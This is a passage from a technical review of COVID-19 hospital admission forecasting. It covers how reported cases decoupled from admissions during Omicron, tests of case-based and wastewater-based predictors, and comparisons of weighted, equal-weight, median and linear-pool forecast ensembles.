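An incidental infection is one that a hospital finds in a patient who came for another reason, such as a broken leg. The patient is counted as a case and an admission at almost the same time, so the case can't help predict the admission. Incidental infections also lower the number of cases per admission. Suppose 10,000 reported cases lead to 300 admissions, or about 33 cases per admission. Another 100 incidental infections would raise the totals to 10,100 cases and 400 admissions, or about 25 cases per admission.

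Reporting delays tend to grow when laboratories and health departments are busiest. If patients enter the hospital five days after their test and results take one day to reach the public count, reported cases lead admissions by four days. If results take four days during a surge, that lead shrinks to one day.

The ratio of today's cases to today's admissions can also change while $p$ and $L$ stay the same. If cases grow at a steady daily rate $r$, the simple model gives

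$$\frac{C(t)}{H(t)} = \frac{e^{rL}}{p}.$$

If $p$ is 5% and admissions lag cases by five days, the ratio of daily cases to daily admissions is 20 when cases are stable. It rises to about 28 when cases grow by 7% a day and falls to about 14 when they shrink by 7% a day. The ratio is higher during growth because today's admissions come from the smaller number of cases five days earlier. A forecaster who compares same-day counts could mistake a change in the ratio for a change in severity.

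### Decoupling in the Omicron wave

Decoupling is a change in the number of reported cases per hospital admission. Wang and colleagues calculated 13.40 cases per admission in the Delta wave and 28.52 in the Omicron wave. The table shows how many admissions 10,000 reported cases would produce at each ratio.

| Ratio | Calculation | Admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 10,000 ÷ 13.40 | 746 |
| Omicron | 10,000 ÷ 28.52 | 351 |

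A model that used the Delta ratio would therefore forecast 2.1 times as many admissions as occurred during Omicron, even with exact case counts. Wang and colleagues' figures cover both the rise and much of the fall of each wave, so the timing effect described above should mostly cancel out and is unlikely to explain a twofold difference.

Cases and admissions still rose and fell together. The correlation between them was 0.62 in Delta and 0.74 in Omicron, on a scale where 1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line. Correlation does not measure the slope of that line. If every case count in a wave doubled and admissions stayed the same, the correlation would not change. So a high correlation is a reason to watch cases, but a forecaster cannot use it to estimate how many beds a given number of cases will fill.

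Wang and colleagues attribute the higher number of reported cases per admission to the variant and to home testing, and mention immunity as another possible reason a smaller share of infections led to admission. However, unreported home tests would have *lowered* the number of reported cases per admission, as would more incidental infections. The share of infected people who needed hospital care therefore probably fell more than the reported ratio suggests. If case counts included half of infections during Delta and a quarter during Omicron, infections per admission would have risen fourfold, from about 27 to 114.

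Wastewater data provide separate evidence that case counts began to miss more infections. CIDRAP's *Wastewater surveillance may be best marker of community COVID-19 prevalence* describes a study that compared reported cases with the amount of virus in sewage. The two matched closely in every county while home testing was rare, but the association weakened over the next two quarters.

The lag between cases and admissions also appears to have changed. Wang and colleagues cite research that found admissions rose an average of about 3.6 days after cases once variants such as Omicron had emerged, compared with about five days from symptoms to admission early in the pandemic. These are slightly different intervals, but in either case hospitals have less than a week to prepare.

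### A direct test in California and Massachusetts

Decoupling would matter less if models could adapt to it. Reich and colleagues tested whether including case counts improved admissions forecasts, using data from October 2020 to July 2022. Earlier studies had used case counts in admissions models, but none covered the period after July 2021, and they did not clearly separate the benefit of case counts from that of other features.

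Reich and colleagues chose California and Massachusetts because both states published case counts by two dates. One was the report date, when a health agency released the result, which most public sources used. The other was closer to the start of illness. Massachusetts used the test date, while California used the earliest known date, which could be the start of symptoms. The researchers call both versions test-date cases. In principle, these counts should give more warning because they remove the reporting delay.

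Reich and colleagues compared models that differed only in their inputs. One used past admissions alone, and the others added either report-date or test-date cases. All were vector autoregressions, which predict several series together from their own recent values. The simplest form is

$$c_t = \beta_1 c_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad h_t = \beta_2 c_{t-1} + \beta_3 h_{t-1} + \eta_t,$$

where $c_t$ and $h_t$ are the fourth roots of cases and admissions on day $t$, the $\beta$s are weights estimated from past data, and $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are random errors. Admissions depend on past cases, but cases depend only on earlier cases. The model forecasts one day ahead, treats that forecast as if it were data, and repeats the step until it reaches day 28. By the later weeks, it is predicting admissions from its own predictions of cases.

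For each set of inputs, the researchers tried 56 versions of the model on forecasts made between December 2020 and early June 2021. They then tested the best version on forecasts from 14 June 2021 to 30 May 2022, which included both Delta and Omicron. The table shows average WIS.

| State | Cases used | WIS, selection period | WIS, test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | 124.8 | 130.0 |
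| California | Report-date, from Johns Hopkins | 114.1 | 130.2 |
| California | Report-date, from the state | 115.4 | 139.3 |
| California | Test-date | 104.8 | 141.3 |
| Massachusetts | None | 19.6 | 26.4 |
| Massachusetts | Report-date, from Johns Hopkins | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| Massachusetts | Test-date | 17.2 | 29.2 |

In both states, forecasts using cases by test date were the most accurate in the selection period and the least accurate in the test period. Compared with using admissions alone, adding these cases lowered WIS in the selection period by 16% in California and 12% in Massachusetts, but raised it in the test period by 9% and 11%. Adding cases by report date improved forecasts in Massachusetts but made no difference or worsened them in California.

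In Massachusetts, the test-date model was more accurate than the others in all but two of the 15 weeks from November 2021 to February 2022. Its errors in those two weeks, near the peak, were so large that they outweighed the rest in its average score. Those weeks matter because hospitals were under the most pressure then. The finding that cases gave no consistent benefit also held when Reich and colleagues compared median scores, which a few bad weeks hardly affect.

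### Leads of zero to four days

To measure how far case counts led hospital admissions, Reich and colleagues shifted the case series by up to 25 days in either direction and looked for the shift that gave the highest correlation with admissions.

| State | Cases used | Shift with the highest correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Test-date | Cases 3 days ahead | 0.87 |
| California | Test-date | Cases 4 days ahead | 0.81 |
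| Massachusetts | Report-date | Same day | 0.87 |
| California | Report-date, from the state | Same day | 0.82 |
| California | Report-date, from Johns Hopkins | Cases 1 day behind | 0.81 |

Cases counted by report date, as in most public sources, did not lead hospital admissions on average. The best time shift between the two was also poorly defined, because correlations stayed above about 0.75 for nearly any shift of up to a week in either direction.

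Whether cases or admissions rose first changed from wave to wave. In Massachusetts, cases rose before admissions in the spring of 2021, but admissions rose first in the summer of 2022. In California, admissions rose first in October 2021 but followed cases by several weeks in the spring of 2022. A model fitted to the lag in either state's earlier wave would have used the wrong lag in the later one.

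The test favoured cases in one respect, by giving every model the final, corrected data, including counts for the forecast date itself that nobody would have had in time. This helps test-date counts most, because counts for the latest three days in Massachusetts and seven days in California are usually too low at first and rise as results arrive. In real use, much of a three- or four-day lead would fall within the period when the counts were still incomplete.

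The test also showed how easily a change in reporting can disrupt a case series. In July 2021, Massachusetts stopped publishing new cases at weekends, and its report-date counts for those days became zeros. Models that had done well in the selection period then did much worse. Reich and colleagues added a step to smooth out the zeros and repeated the selection, and they acknowledge that the test data therefore influenced the design. A forecaster working at the time would probably have made the same fix, but only after noticing the problem. Admissions data were more reliable because hospitals had to report them, and typically more than 95% did so each day.

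### Two forecasts with opposite results

Reich and colleagues closely examined two forecasts, one for California on 12 July 2021, as the Delta wave began, and one for Massachusetts on 3 January 2022, just before the Omicron peak. The table shows each model's prediction of admissions 28 days later, with 80% intervals.

| Cases used | California, 9 August 2021 | 80% interval | Massachusetts, 31 January 2022 | 80% interval |
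|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-date | 699 | 358–1,313 | 1,559 | 1,032–2,423 |
| Report-date, from Johns Hopkins | 319 | 156–633 | 433 | 268–691 |
| None | 458 | 174–989 | 441 | 258–703 |
| **Observed admissions** | **976** | | **198** | |

In California, adding cases counted by test date brought the forecast much closer to actual admissions, while adding cases counted by report date made it less accurate than using no case data. In Massachusetts, every model predicted too many admissions, and none of the prediction intervals contained the actual number. The forecast that used test-date cases there was nearly eight times too high.

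Both test-date forecasts extended the recent growth in cases. California's cases kept rising for four weeks after the 12 July forecast. The test-date model predicted 11,343 cases a day for 9 August, and the actual average was 12,840. Massachusetts' cases had quadrupled in three weeks, from 4,461 to 18,031 a day, and the model predicted 83,520 a day by 31 January. Instead, they peaked at 23,204 on 8 January, five days after the forecast, and then fell to 4,726.

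Cases counted by test date respond quickly to changes in growth. This improves forecasts during the rise but worsens them most near the peak, as with the simple growth rule in the Omicron wave. The other two Massachusetts forecasts did better largely because they predicted little growth.

Dividing the predicted cases by the predicted admissions shows how much of each error came from cases and how much from the ratio.

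| | California, test-date | California, report-date | Massachusetts, test-date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast cases | 11,343 | 3,602 | 83,520 |
| Observed cases | 12,840 | 12,137 | 4,726 |
| Forecast cases ÷ observed cases | 0.88 | 0.30 | 17.7 |
| Cases per admission, forecast | 16.2 | 11.3 | 53.6 |
| Cases per admission, observed | 13.2 | 12.4 | 23.9 |
| Forecast admissions ÷ observed admissions | 0.72 | 0.33 | 7.9 |

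The calculation is rough because it divides one median by another and compares single days, but in Massachusetts the error clearly came from the case forecast. That forecast was almost 18 times too high, while the error in the ratio of cases to admissions lowered the admissions forecast and made it less wrong. At the actual ratio of only 24 cases per admission, the case forecast would have implied about 3,500 admissions.

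The Massachusetts ratio of cases to same-day admissions fell from 53 on 3 January to 24 on 31 January. Most of that fall could have come from timing, because cases peaked five days before admissions. With that lag and the observed growth and decline in cases, the simple model predicts that the ratio would halve even if the share of cases admitted never changed.

Cases peaked before admissions, but on Monday 10 January that peak was only two days old. The latest three days of test-date counts were usually incomplete, so a forecaster could not have known whether cases were falling or reports were late. A week later, case counts might have given some warning.

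### Good admissions forecasts need good case forecasts

When admissions lag cases by four days, a 7-day admissions forecast needs three days of future case counts, a 14-day forecast needs ten, and a 28-day forecast needs 24. Meakin and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving admissions models the case counts that later occurred, to simulate a perfect case forecast.

They forecast admissions at up to 129 National Health Service trusts in England, each a small group of hospitals, on 30 dates between October 2020 and April 2021. One of their models was a more realistic version of the simple model above:

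$$H(t) = p\sum_k f_k\,C(t-k),$$

where $f_k$ is the proportion of those admissions that occur $k$ days after the case report. This spreads admissions over several days instead of giving everyone the same lag. The researchers fitted each model to only the latest six weeks of data, so that it could adapt as the relationship changed.

Seven days ahead, the model's relative WIS works out at 0.79, compared with 0.84 for a combination of methods that used only past admissions, so cases helped a little. At 14 days, the model was worse than a forecast of no change, with a relative WIS of 1.09. That score fell to 0.67 when the researchers replaced the case forecasts with the actual future cases.

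The model's worst forecasts included those of 3 and 10 January 2021. England entered a national lockdown on 6 January, and admissions peaked on 12 January. The case forecasts assumed that each infected person would keep infecting the same number of others, so they could not account for the effect of the lockdown. The Massachusetts admissions model, which used a different method, had the same problem a year later.

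Even with perfect case forecasts, a second model, a regression on cases seven days earlier, did worse than the baseline on four of the 30 dates at 14 days. On 13 December 2020, when the Alpha variant was beginning to spread, knowing future cases lowered its relative WIS only from 1.33 to 0.99. Meakin and colleagues suggest that changes in the share of cases admitted, or in the delay before admission, may explain part of the remaining error. For an average of their three models, perfect case forecasts lowered WIS at 14 days by only about 15%, because the other models already offset many of the errors.

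### The end of published case forecasts

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. Their 95% intervals contained the reported count less than half the time during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, this was true even of the Hub ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts.

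At state level, only seven of the 22 teams' models beat the baseline over the whole period. While cases were rising or falling, the baseline beat most models only because its intervals were wider. Models most often forecast a likely increase for weeks when cases were peaking, the same mistake that was so damaging in Massachusetts. One team's ensemble, LNQ-ens1, had coverage of at least 90% at every geographic level, but it stopped submitting in June 2021, so it made no forecasts for the Delta or Omicron surges.

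CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, after the worst results on record. In the last set it posted, the outcomes for most places fell outside the 95% intervals at every horizon. The December date comes from *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, which CDC staff co-wrote. A notice from the Department of Health and Human Services, *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), shows that the halt was in force by 26 January. Under the notice, CDC would keep collecting and analysing case forecasts but would not summarize them until their performance had improved for a sustained period.

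CDC continued to publish admissions forecasts, even though some of the models behind them relied on case forecasts of their own.

### A changed ratio or too little warning?

Cases may have failed as a predictor either because they stopped tracking admissions as closely as before, which made a useful signal misleading, or because they never gave enough warning to predict admissions several weeks ahead.

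An error in the growth of cases compounds, so it should increase with the forecast horizon, while a wrong ratio of admissions to cases multiplies the forecast by about the same factor every day. A wrong ratio should also be easy to spot, because the forecast will disagree with the admissions that hospitals are already reporting.

Reich and colleagues' results fit the second pattern. Test-date models were about as accurate as the others up to 14 days ahead and clearly worse beyond 21 days. These results are not conclusive, because all the models also used recent admissions, which would have corrected much of any error in the ratio in the first days. But together with the Massachusetts forecast and the English experiment, they suggest that the lack of warning was the main problem at three and four weeks.

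The change in the ratio of admissions to cases probably mattered more for models trained on long histories. Wang and colleagues' network, which learned mostly from data before Omicron, became much less accurate when they added cases in connected states. A model fitted to the latest six weeks could have adjusted to the new ratio much sooner, but it would still have needed to predict when cases would peak.

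Some evidence does support using case counts as a predictor. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* points out that US death forecasts and French hospitalization forecasts both performed well and generally used cases as an input. The longer lag between infection and death helps explain why the death forecasts did well. The French result is harder to interpret because strong performance doesn't show how much cases contributed.

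### Searches, surveys and mobility

A better leading indicator would have to change before cases do and keep a stable relationship with admissions. McDonald and colleagues tested whether several candidates improved case forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* summarizes the research as showing that internet searches, medical claims and online surveys improved accuracy only modestly.

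Reich and colleagues cite evidence that data on people's movements also became less useful for predicting transmission as behaviour changed during the pandemic. The risk of a trip to a shop could differ greatly between April 2020 and 2022, depending on masks, immunity and the variant in circulation.

### Wastewater as a substitute for cases

Wastewater data look more promising because infected people shed the virus whether or not they take a test. Laboratories measure the virus's genetic material in samples from sewage plants, so home testing does not distort the measurements.

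Syracuse University's *Research Shows Wastewater Testing Improves Predictions for COVID-19 Hospital Admissions* (2023) describes a study led by Dustin Hill that found wastewater more useful than clinical data. The study's abstract, *Wastewater surveillance provides 10 days forecasting of COVID-19*, reports that wastewater levels correlated with admissions up to ten days later, and that models with wastewater were 15% more accurate than models with clinical cases only. But outperforming case-only models is a weak test if cases add little predictive information beyond past admissions. A hospital that already knows its own recent admissions needs to compare forecasts that use that record with and without wastewater data.

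In *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025) tested whether wastewater data improve forecasts of hospital admissions. From June 2022 to the end of 2023, wastewater levels led admissions by up to eight days, and the correlation between them reached 0.86. But adding wastewater data to the models did not significantly improve forecasts seven days ahead. The best model used only past admissions and had an average error of 4.76%.

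An eight-day lead should be most useful at this horizon, so the result is discouraging. One possible explanation is that recent admissions already contain most of the same information when a trend is steady. An earlier signal adds the most when the trend changes suddenly, but the test period began after the first Omicron wave, so the German study doesn't show whether wastewater would have helped in January 2022.

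Olesen (2023), a CDC scientist, concludes in his slides *Lessons from wastewater* that models using only wastewater "will not demonstrably outperform eyeballing of hospitalization data trends". He calls combining wastewater with other data difficult but promising.

Wastewater's lead over admissions is no more fixed than that of cases. *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*, a review, reports results from two Canadian cities before and after mass vaccination:

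| City | Lead over admissions, before | Correlation, before | Lead over admissions, after | Correlation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 10–14 days | 0.81 | 3–4 days | 0.95 |
| Hamilton | 10–14 days | 0.68 | 3–4 days | 0.84 |

The signal became more strongly correlated with hospital admissions but lost most of its lead time. As with cases in the Omicron wave, the stronger correlation did not make it more useful for planning ahead.

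The amount of virus in sewage per admission can also change, for instance when vaccines prevent severe illness but not infection. Forecasters may be able to avoid part of this problem by using the signal's growth rate instead of its level. If a new variant doubles the amount of virus per admission and the ratio then stays constant, wastewater levels and admissions still grow at the same rate. *The impact of signal variability on COVID-19 epidemic growth rate estimation* (2025) estimates growth rates from wastewater and finds that they can give early warning of rising admissions.

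*Joint Modeling of Two Stochastic Processes, with Application to Learning Hospitalization Dynamics* (2026) models wastewater levels and hospital admissions in Ottawa together. It still has to assume what share of infections became known cases, and it estimates the number of infections under three scenarios for that share. Wastewater data can make a model less dependent on case counts, but the number of people infected remains uncertain.

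The US wastewater network was also much smaller during the two surges than it later became. It grew from 209 sampling sites in September 2020 to more than 1,500 in December 2022, when it covered about 47% of the population (Alhassan, Karami and colleagues, 2025, *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*). Even in early 2024, CDC's *wastewater-informed-covid-forecasting* project used only admissions data for states where wastewater data were missing or unreliable.

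For forecasts of three or four weeks, wastewater data have the same basic limit as case counts. Alhassan and colleagues cite findings that wastewater leads admissions by 2 to 12 days, depending on the place. A 28-day admissions forecast would therefore still require predicting wastewater levels at least 16 days ahead.

### What variant data could add

Genetic sequencing could help with decoupling more directly, by showing how quickly a new variant is replacing the old one. Suppose the whole change in the ratio between Delta and Omicron came from the variant. The expected number of admissions would then depend on Omicron's share of cases:

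| Omicron's share of cases | Admissions per 10,000 cases | Cases per admission |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 746 | 13.4 |
| 25% | 647 | 15.4 |
| 50% | 548 | 18.2 |
| 75% | 450 | 22.2 |
| 100% | 351 | 28.5 |

Sequencing provides the first column, so a forecaster could adjust the ratio each week instead of waiting to see the change in admissions. But in early December 2021, nobody could estimate the last row because too few Omicron patients had entered US hospitals, and early figures from other countries reflected different levels of immunity and testing. A forecaster who guessed that row correctly would still have had to predict when Omicron cases would peak.

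## Weighted against equal-weight ensembles

The Hub's weighted ensemble scored worse than its equal-weight ensemble on hospital admissions in both the Delta and Omicron waves. The weighted version left out the models with the poorest recent scores and gave the most weight to the best. Its weights were based on the previous 12 weeks, but a model could go from best to worst within a few weeks when an epidemic turned.

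### How the Hub set the weights

Each week the Hub ranked the component models by their relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and kept the best ten. Only about a dozen models forecast admissions, so this step removed few of them and the weights did most of the work. Ray and colleagues give the weight of model $m$ as

$$w^m = \frac{e^{-\theta\,\text{rWIS}^m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{-\theta\,\text{rWIS}^{m'}}},$$

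where $\text{rWIS}^m$ is the model's relative WIS over the 12 weeks and the sum covers all the selected models, so that the weights add up to 1. The number $\theta$ controls how strongly the weights favour good scores. At $\theta = 0$ every model counts equally. The Hub chose $\theta$ afresh each week by trying a range of values and keeping the one that would have given the ensemble the lowest WIS over the same 12 weeks.

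The ensemble then takes a weighted median at each quantile level. It sorts the models' values from lowest to highest, adds up their weights in that order, and takes the value at which the total reaches one half. The table shows the calculation for five invented central forecasts, ignoring the interpolation that the Hub's software does between neighbouring values.

| Relative WIS | Forecast | Weight, θ = 0 | Weight, θ = 2 | Weight, θ = 10 |
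|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 105 | 20% | 25% | 24% |
| 1.0 | 110 | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 180 | 20% | 30% | 64% |
| 1.3 | 400 | 20% | 9% | 0.2% |
| **Weighted median** | | **110** | **110** | **180** |

At $\theta = 10$ the model with the best record has more than half the weight, so the "ensemble" is effectively that one model.

### Results for cases and deaths

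Ray and colleagues developed their methods on forecasts from July 2020 to April 2021. They fixed the settings on 3 May 2021 and tested them on forecasts made from then until 14 March 2022, which included the Delta and Omicron surges. They calculated each week's weights using only the data available that week. The forecasts were for weekly cases and deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead. The study did not test hospital admissions, although the Hub used the same method for its weighted admissions ensemble.

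In the development period, weighting improved forecasts of both cases and deaths. In the test period, it still improved death forecasts but made case forecasts worse, raising their average WIS by about 2,400 cases. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub switched its official death forecasts to the weighted method in the week of 15 November 2021 and kept equal weights for admissions.

The difference came from the component models. Two models, Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, forecast deaths well month after month, so their past scores were a sound reason to trust them. No model did this for cases after LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting in June 2021. The weighted ensemble then relied more on Karlen-pypm, which in July was the only model in the Hub to predict rapid growth at the start of Delta. Its score was the best by a wide margin at that time but the worst a few weeks later, because it predicted further growth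 as the wave began to wane. The ensemble raised Karlen-pypm's weight just as the model's forecasts got worse. The same happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave.

Ray and colleagues also calculated, in hindsight, the weights that would have worked best each week. These weights were only weakly related from one week to the next, so even a perfect estimate of one week's best weights would have been a poor guide to the next week's.

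All the ensembles tended to forecast too high at peaks. Weighting reduced this error for deaths and increased it for cases. Ray and colleagues suggest that the best death models could use reported cases to predict a change in direction, whereas the best case models often just extended the latest trend. Hospital admission forecasts are probably more like case forecasts, at least three or four weeks ahead, because cases lead admissions by only a few days.

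In January 2022 the researchers tried capping the weight of any single model. For cases, the best caps were around 0.2 or 0.3, and most of the improvement came near the peaks of waves. For deaths, a cap of 0.3 or more made little difference. The Hub adopted a cap of 0.3 that month. In the example above, that cap would keep $\theta$ at about 2 and the forecast at 110. The evidence for the cap is weaker than the study's other evidence because the researchers chose the cap after seeing the forecasts fail.

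### Past scores at a turning point

On 3 January 2022, a 12-week scoring record went back to forecasts made on 11 October. Admissions had been rising for only two weeks, so most of the scores came from a different phase of the epidemic. As the wave grew and the peak approached, the weights could also shift too far toward models that had predicted the rise. WIS rises with the number of admissions, so a few weeks of steep growth can dominate a model's average.

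The two simple rules from the Omicron section show how much this can hurt accuracy. One extends last week's growth rate in admissions for two more weeks, and the other holds admissions constant. Suppose a forecaster always uses the rule that did better on the latest forecast with a known outcome.

| Latest week | Rule with the better record | Its error | Error of the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
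| 3–9 January | Growth continues | +14,800 | −200 |
| 10–16 January | No change | +4,200 | +8,100 |
| 17–23 January | No change | +6,700 | +4,000 |
| 24–30 January | No change | +7,800 | +3,500 |

The forecaster picks the worse rule three times out of four. Its average error is about 8,400 admissions a day, compared with 7,600 for always assuming growth, 4,700 for always assuming no change and 6,100 for averaging the two rules. Adding up all the known errors since late December doesn't help here, because it leads to the same four choices.

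Weights can also do harm when the models' skill is constant, because a short record measures skill poorly. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, connect this to the forecast combination puzzle, economists' name for the finding that equal weights often match or beat weights based on past performance, although in theory the right weights should do better. Suppose two models have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best weights, 55% and 45%, give a combined variance of 0.545, while equal weights give 0.550, so knowing the models' skill exactly reduces the variance by less than 1%. If a lucky run by the better model leads the forecaster to give it 70% of the weight, the variance rises to 0.598, about 9% higher than with equal weights.

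One remedy is to let the weights move only partway from equality. *Real-time COVID-19 hospital admissions forecasting with leading indicators and ensemble methods* (Mellor, Christie and colleagues, 2023) describes how the UK Health Security Agency tried this on hospital admissions in England. The agency combined four models in three ways: a plain average, weights from the previous week's WIS, and weights from a regression of recent admissions on the models' past forecasts. In a Bayesian version of the regression, each weight started at 0.25 and moved away from it only if the data supported the change.

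Their ensembles beat every individual model, and did better over 21 days than the individual models did over 14. One of the four models extrapolates the current growth rate, which works well during steady growth or decline but fails at peaks. The other three use Google searches or contacts with the NHS 111 health line, which can give some warning of a turning point. The danger, as in the US, is that a regression fitted to weeks of steady growth would tend to favour the extrapolating model shortly before it failed.

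### Tests in Europe

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts for 32 countries. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, compared ways of combining its case and death forecasts from March 2021 to March 2022. They weighted each model in inverse proportion to its relative WIS. This weighting is mild, giving a model with a relative WIS of 0.7 1.9 times the weight of one with 1.3, compared with about 400 times under the US formula with $\theta = 10$.

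The table shows each method's average score relative to the baseline, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Mean, equal weights | Mean, weighted | Median, equal weights | Median, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 2 weeks | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Cases, 3 weeks | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Cases, 4 weeks | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, 1 week | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
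| Deaths, 2 weeks | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Deaths, 3 weeks | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The weighted median never beat the equal-weight median, and it trailed it most at three and four weeks ahead. Weighting did improve the mean ensemble's forecasts of deaths, presumably by reducing the influence of models that sometimes made absurd forecasts. The equal-weight median gave the same protection without needing past scores.

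Ray and colleagues also tried their US method on the European forecasts, and it did worse than equal weights for both cases and deaths. Part of the reason may be specific to Europe, where about half the models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best could leave some countries with very few forecasts.

Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing models separately for each of five countries with many forecasts. On each of 52 dates, they selected the best 3, 5, 8 or 10 models of the past four weeks and combined them with or without weights. On average, these ensembles performed almost the same as ensembles of every model. The clearest exception was cases in Poland, where selection helped. The researchers found nothing distinctive about the models chosen there and think chance may explain the improvement.

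### Mean or median when few models expect a surge

Whether the mean or the median is better depends on how likely the outlying models are to be right. The five forecasts in the first table (100, 105, 110, 180 and 400) have a median of 110 and a mean of 179.

| Actual admissions | Error of the median | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 80 too low | 11 too low |
| 105 | 5 too high | 74 too high |

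If 190 and 105 are the only two possible outcomes, the mean has the smaller expected error only if the chance of 190 is above 50%. But if a hospital considers being one bed short three times as bad as having one bed too many, the mean becomes the better choice once the chance of 190 passes 25%.

The mean did well in this example partly by accident, because it depended on a forecast of 400 that was more than twice the outcome. In the US tests, the equal-weight mean and median scored similarly in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly when one model submitted an extreme forecast.

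Using the median protected the ensemble from absurd forecasts, but it also shifted the whole forecast distribution down. This made calibration worse for cases, where the ensemble's forecasts already tended to be too low. Screening out absurd forecasts before taking a mean risks discarding accurate ones too, as the Hub's early admissions screen did. Ray and colleagues point out that sometimes only one or two models captured exponential growth accurately.

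### How many models an ensemble needs

In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of ensemble size. For US COVID-19 hospital admissions, they took 17 models that had submitted nearly all the possible forecasts and built an equal-weight median ensemble from every combination of them. They did the same for COVID-19 cases and deaths and for influenza admissions, but used a different kind of average for influenza-like illness.

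Every ensemble of more than three models beat the baseline over the test period. Adding more models improved the average score only slightly but made poor results less likely. For influenza admissions, going from four models to seven improved the average score by 2% and cut the spread between ensembles, measured by the interquartile range, by 56.5%.

Past performance was more useful for choosing groups of models than for choosing individual ones. Across the five datasets, an ensemble of the best individual models beat a random ensemble of the same size 63% of the time. When Fox and colleagues chose the combination that had performed best as a group, it beat the random ensemble 87.9% of the time. A group of four chosen this way did about as well as the Hub's published ensemble, which used all the models. One likely reason is that a group's past score reflects whether its members' errors cancel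 out, which individual scores don't measure.

Becker and colleagues reached a similar number in Europe, where most of the gain came from the first three or four models. They advise forecasting hubs to collect about four to six models and take an unweighted median of their forecasts.

Errors that models share explain why the gains level off. Suppose each of $n$ models has an error with variance $s^2$, and any two errors have correlation $r$. The variance of their average adds up $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, and divides the total by $n^2$:

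$$\frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

The second term in the brackets shrinks as models join. The first does not.

| Number of models | Variance at r = 0.1 | Variance at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² |
| 4 | 0.33 s² | 0.85 s² |
| 10 | 0.19 s² | 0.82 s² |
| 100 | 0.11 s² | 0.80 s² |

When the errors of ten models have a correlation of 0.8, their average has a typical error only 9% smaller than a single model's, compared with 56% smaller at a correlation of 0.1. A surge probably raises the correlation, since every model uses the same recent admissions and none has data on the coming peak. The formula also leaves out any error common to all the models. If each model's forecasts are 50 too high on average, the ensemble's forecasts will also be 50 too high on average.

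A shortage of models probably does not explain the failed national forecast of 3 January 2022. CDC's ensemble then drew on seven modelling groups, more than Fox and colleagues' minimum. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, doubling the number of groups would have reduced the ensemble's error variance only from 0.83 to 0.81 s².

Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from combining more varied models, although variety should in theory help. Ensembles that mixed mechanistic and statistical models did about as well as ensembles of a single type. These labels may measure variety poorly, because a compartmental model and a statistical model can both assume that current growth will continue. Ray and colleagues suggest grouping models with similar forecasts and giving each group equal weight.

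### Averaging probabilities instead of quantiles

Nearly all the ensembles described so far combine the models' values at each quantile level. The alternative is to pick a number of admissions and average the probabilities that the models give to it. Statisticians call this a linear pool, and Fox and colleagues used one for influenza-like illness. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, set out the two methods. If model $i$ gives a probability $F_i(x)$ that admissions will be $x$ or fewer, the pool's probability is

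$$F(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x),$$

and its variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\mu)^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of each model's forecast and $\mu$ is the pool's mean. The second sum measures how much the models disagree. Averaging quantiles treats disagreement as noise and cancels it out, while the pool treats each model as a possible version of the future.

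For example, suppose two equally weighted models forecast hospital admissions with normal distributions, one centred on 100 and the other on 200, each with a standard deviation of 20.

| | Quantiles averaged | Probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 150 | 150 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 54 |
| 95% interval | 111–189 | 67–233 |

The quantile average's 95% interval excludes the central forecasts of both models, while the pool's interval includes them. If the two models had agreed on 150, the two methods would have given identical results.

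Shandross and colleagues compared the methods on US influenza admissions in two seasons, from January to June 2022 and from October 2022 to May 2023, using forecasts from 42 models.

| Method | WIS | Average error of the central forecast | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities averaged | 34.4 | 52.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 37.7 | 52.1 | 48% | 81% |
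| Mean of quantiles | 39.5 | 54.6 | 46% | 78% |
| Baseline | 47.1 | 57.2 | 50% | 78% |

The pool's WIS was 9% lower than that of the median, the COVID-19 Hub's method. The pool's central forecasts were no better, so the gain came from its wider intervals. It did best in the second season, which had an unusually large peak, whereas the quantile methods were more reliable in the milder season. In calm periods, pools often produce intervals that are too wide. Forecasters can narrow them with an adjustment called a beta transformation, but this again requires them to judge how uncertain the coming weeks are.

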